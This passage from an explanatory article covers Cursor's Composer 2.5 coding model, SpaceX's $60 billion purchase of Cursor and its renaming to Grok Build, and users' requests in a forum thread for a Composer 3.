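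The idea of training a model inside its own harness has lasted better. Cursor also used data from its own product for Grok 4.5, but admitted that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left the model's score out of the announcement.

### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX had secured the right to buy Cursor in April, a month before Composer 2.5 came out. It could either pay $60 billion for the company or pay $10 billion for their work together, according to The Batch. (Moon describes the $10 billion as an investment.)

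SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June, days after SpaceX's shares began trading, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. It completed the purchase on 14 August. Two days earlier, Cursor and SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6, which Cursor called an early look at what the two could build together. Cursor also promised customers that SpaceX's GPUs would allow it to offer more capable models at lower cost.

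The Next Web gives arguments for and against paying $60 billion for Cursor. Businesses were starting to use open-source harnesses that send each job to a cheap model, and some claimed savings of 97%. If companies compete on cost per task, one that owns its GPUs has an advantage. But if customers can easily replace the harness, $60 billion is a lot to pay for one. Composer 2.5 supports both arguments, because it helped Cursor depend less on expensive suppliers, but Cursor had built it from a model that anyone could download.

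By then the three best-known coding tools each belonged to a company that also trained the models. tbreak lists Cursor under SpaceXAI, Codex under OpenAI and Claude Code under Anthropic.

On 30 November, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build and merged it with the existing command-line tool of that name. According to AlternativeTo, the editor kept Cursor's harness, which now also runs the command-line tool. Users can still choose models from Anthropic, Google and others. From 7 December, people who call the agent from Slack or GitHub have to write @Build instead of @Cursor.

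### No Composer 3 so far

Cursor has not released a Composer 3. Some users expected one because Cursor announced a much larger model in May, but the joint work with SpaceXAI came out as Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

Composer 2.5 is still available, and in late November every paid plan included it. In early December the product page was still up, under a banner announcing the new name, and on it the company described Composer as its most price-efficient coding model. But Cursor no longer features it prominently. In early November, the models menu on the home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer.

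Some customers are eager for a successor. In the forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*, the first poster calls Composer 2.5 slightly outdated but praises its value for money. Several people prefer Composer 2.5 to the newer Grok 4.6. One uses Composer every day and Opus 5 for difficult work, and finds Grok's phrasing artificial and awkward. Another, who has four of the most expensive subscriptions, has started looking at other tools. A thread with that title naturally attracts Composer's admirers, so it isn't evidence of what most customers think.

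After complaints that it had not replied officially, Cursor said it still supported Composer 2.5 and still planned to release new models of that size. It had said almost the same when it introduced Grok 4.5 in July. Neither statement gives a date or mentions a Composer 3. Some users suspect the next small model will be called Grok too.
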